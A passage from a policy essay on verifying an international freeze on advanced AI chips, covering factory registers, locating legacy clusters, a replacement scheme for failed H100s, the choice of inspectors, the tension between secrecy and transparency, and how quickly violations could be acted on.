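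The draft would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few plants exist, and they think it is currently impossible to build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because outside estimates of China's output vary too widely for them to tell whether chips in a new data centre were made in China or smuggled in. To be allowed to keep producing chips, the Chinese government would have to open some of its most sensitive plants to inspectors.

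China might object to any such agreement with Taiwan. But Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC's facilities without settling Taiwan's status.

### Chips made before the count began

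A factory register would cover only chips made after it started. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed about 1.1 million to China and most of the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking just for large data centres and relied entirely on public sources. A government could find many more chips by demanding sales records and inspecting the buyers.

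Large chip clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect quite a difficult search below 100. They would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest by the second year.

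That timetable does not fit the draft treaty, which requires countries to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. After that deadline, inspectors could not tell an honest government that was still searching from one that was hiding chips. A negotiated text would need a later deadline for small clusters, or a way for governments to report what they had not finished checking.

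To find smaller sites, governments could interview cooling engineers and server sellers, and offer to buy chips from their owners. Inspectors could also check for data centres inside aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity. Owners of smuggled chips would be especially reluctant to come forward. An amnesty might persuade some of them, but it would let the country under the freeze keep chips that the United States had tried to stop it from getting.

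Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter after factories produced better ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Their argument is stronger under a freeze, because if a country can't import newer chips, its hidden old ones remain as useful as most of those it has declared.

### Replacing 4,500 failed chips a year

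Suppose a country freezes its stock at one million H100s and may replace those that fail. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, staff replaced 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. The same rate would give:

1,000,000 × 0.0045 = 4,500 replacements a year

About 375 chips would fail each month, or 4,500 a year. If the failures were independent, the annual total would rarely differ from that by more than about 130 by chance. A country that asked for 6,000 replacements in a year would therefore need to show a cause other than chance.

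The failure rate is uncertain because the centre had only 1,056 chips. A rate of 0.45 per cent means about five failures a year, and ten would have raised the estimate to about 9,500 replacements. The drafters of a freeze would do better to set a provisional allowance and revise it after inspectors have examined a year or two of failures.

The failed chips matter as much as the new ones. If the country reported 4,500 chips as broken each year but kept them working, it would have 22,500 extra after five years. The draft treaty therefore counts broken chips as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and it bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission. A replacement clause could build on these rules by letting the country import new chips in exchange for those certified as destroyed.

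1. The data centre reports the serial number of a failed chip, and inspectors check it against the register.
2. Inspectors examine the chip, seal it in a container and take it to a store that both sides can watch.
3. The two sides destroy the stored chips together, perhaps once a month, and sign a certificate that lists the serial numbers.
4. The supplier sends the same number of replacements, and inspectors add them to the register when they arrive.

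Inspectors cannot verify a dead chip's identity cryptographically, so somebody could surrender a replica with a copied label and keep the real chip running. To catch this, inspectors would need to open at least a sample of the packages and look at the silicon. The country should also have witnesses present when it destroys chips, unlike Iraq, which destroyed weapons without them.

### When a newer chip has the "same effectiveness"

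The Korean armistice required replacements of the same type and effectiveness. The easiest way to follow this rule would be to replace each H100 with another H100, but Nvidia will not make H100s indefinitely. The supplier could stockpile them before production stopped. Ten years of replacements would come to 45,000 chips, or about US$1.4 billion at 2025 prices, and more if chips failed more often as they aged. The stockpile would have to be kept outside the frozen country so that its government could not seize it.

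If a country could replace its H100s with newer chips, the parties would have to decide how many of the newer chips equal an H100. The draft treaty compares chips by total processing performance, the same measure that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses. On that measure an H200 equals one H100, because both do calculations at the same speed. But an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100. Replacing 4,500 H100s with H200s would therefore leave the country's official computing power unchanged while giving it much more memory, which helps with large models.

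Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed, but their draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Ten H200s would exceed that limit, so swapping chips that looked equal in speed could push a small cluster over the memory threshold.

The difference grows with later generations. If a new chip had 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, replacing 4,500 H100s one for one would add the equivalent of 6,750 H100s in the first year. To keep total computing power constant, the country should receive only 1,800 of the new chips. The country might object that the new chips would not fit in its old servers and that it had to replace whole eight-chip machines in which only one chip had failed. Inspectors would then have to take away seven working chips for every failed one.

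A new chip can be better than an old one even if both get the same performance score. The score counts bits as well as operations, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. A developer who has learned to work with shorter numbers will finish sooner on the new chip. Newer chips may also use less electricity for the same work, which would make them easier to hide. A workable clause would probably set separate limits on computing power and memory, and let a technical committee add other measures later.

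### Who should do the inspecting?

Rival governments could inspect each other, invite third states or set up an agency.

| | The rival itself | Third states | An international agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good if each side has inspectors in the other's country | Easier to admit, but also easier to ignore | As much as the treaty gives it |
| Expertise | Strong in both the United States and China | Strong mainly in countries that sell chips or equipment | Has to recruit, often from the same few countries |
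| Secrecy | Worst, because inspectors work for an adversary | Better, unless they share information with an ally | Better, if staff keep what they learn confidential |
| Veto | None over reports to its own government | Depends on voting rules and membership | Depends on its governing council |
| Trust | High at home, low elsewhere | High only if both sides accept them as neutral | Potentially the widest, but it has to earn it |

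Mutual inspection has the best record in this history, because of the inspections at Votkinsk and Magna. But the American commander at Votkinsk had to convince only Washington, whereas chip inspectors might have to persuade dozens of governments to stop a trade worth billions of dollars. Those governments might discount an American accusation against China, or a Chinese one against the United States.

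Third states have the weakest case for serving as inspectors. The four neutral countries that supervised the Korean armistice split evenly, and on the Indochina commission, which side had a majority depended on India's foreign policy. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have the expertise to inspect chip factories, but their companies sell to the countries involved and their governments have close ties to Washington. A less involved country would probably have to borrow experts from elsewhere.

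An agency modelled on the IAEA could keep the register and inspect factories in countries that were not subject to the freeze. Its staff would gain experience over many visits. But it would have no satellites or spies of its own and would rely on governments to tell it where to look, as the IAEA did at Fallujah in 1991. If its council were divided, the agency could also become deadlocked, as the commission in Korea did.

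The draft treaty combines the agency with mutual inspection, which seems the best arrangement for a freeze. American and Chinese inspectors could work together at declared data centres while the agency counted chips at the factories. For this to work, each group must be able to report without the others' consent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could use export controls to test verification methods before relying on them in an agreement. Such tests would help with counting and record-keeping, but American officials visiting Malaysia would learn little about how China would treat them under a treaty.

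### The conflict between openness and secrecy

An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and strategy, argues that AI verification faces a more severe form of a conflict that arose in talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but an inspector who came to check might also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

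Data centres are large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to monitor than biological laboratories. But the same chips may serve a shopping website, a military programme and a company's most valuable research. An inspector who measures how heavily the chips are used can learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. If inspectors look less closely to protect these secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

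AI could increase the risk that inspections expose secrets, because better analysis helps inspectors spot violations but also lets them infer more from the same records. A government that hands over harmless-looking data today has to consider what a rival's software might extract from it in five years. According to the article, a country that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would also have little reason to accept monitoring, however well it protected secrets.

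The article proposes "filterability", which means designing the system so that inspectors receive evidence of compliance but not the secrets around it. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors have collected and kept. Harack and colleagues' shared data centre would serve this purpose, since its machines could analyse sensitive records and release only the result. Baker and colleagues would let both sides vet the monitoring devices in advance. At military sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated methods and admit fewer foreigners. The article calls it a conjecture that filtering could work against a determined state.

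An import freeze makes secrets easier to protect, because inspectors need serial numbers and do not have to examine anyone's models or data. This would keep many secrets safe, but not all of them. Replacement requests would show how often chips were failing and perhaps how hard their owners were using them. A rival could also use the register's record of chip locations to target missiles. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, but the inspected country's military would see this as a threat.

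A country could limit that risk by encrypting each entry in its register separately. It would hand over the whole file on the first day, then give inspectors the key to an entry only when they chose to visit that site. The country could not change the entry after learning where inspectors were going, and its rival would not get a complete map of the sites at once. But inspectors could no longer compare the whole register with the factories' records. As in the larger conflict the article describes, negotiators would have to choose between allowing that comparison and keeping the locations secret.

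### Acting on a finding in time

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspected a violation would notify the accused country, the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. But both the United States and China would have to agree, so the council could not formally find against either.

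The draft would also allow any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes and which the council would review afterwards. Members would normally be expected to try sanctions and other measures first. In a dispute between the two leading powers, each would therefore judge the other. Inspectors could still make that judgement more accurate, but they could not stop a government from acting on a mistaken one, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

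How fast the inspection system has to work depends on what the hidden chips could do. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit they propose, 10²⁴ operations. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful models of 2024 used about ten times as many operations, which would take the same clusters about ten times as long.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
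|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 117 days | Over 3 years |

If a government waited five days for an explanation and another day for access to the site, a cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the lower limit several times over before inspectors arrived. The same inspection would probably find a cluster of 1,000 chips about halfway to the limit. A warning about the larger cluster would be useful only if it came while somebody was still collecting the chips or preparing the building.

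An import freeze may allow more time to detect violations, since smuggled chips have to arrive and be installed before they can be used. But small shipments add up, and a smuggler who brought in 1,000 chips a month could install almost 3,000 between quarterly updates of the register. If inspectors found the chips after three months, the parties might still be able to remove them before they became a serious military asset.

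The parties could save time by agreeing on some consequences in advance. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what was behind a locked door. A freeze could also automatically suspend deliveries of replacement chips whenever a country blocked an inspection, until the inspectors had been inside. Like the Security Council's rule on sanctions relief for Belgrade, this would not require a vote. The penalty would be mild, since a country with a million chips would go without about 375 replacements a month, but suppliers could impose it the same day.
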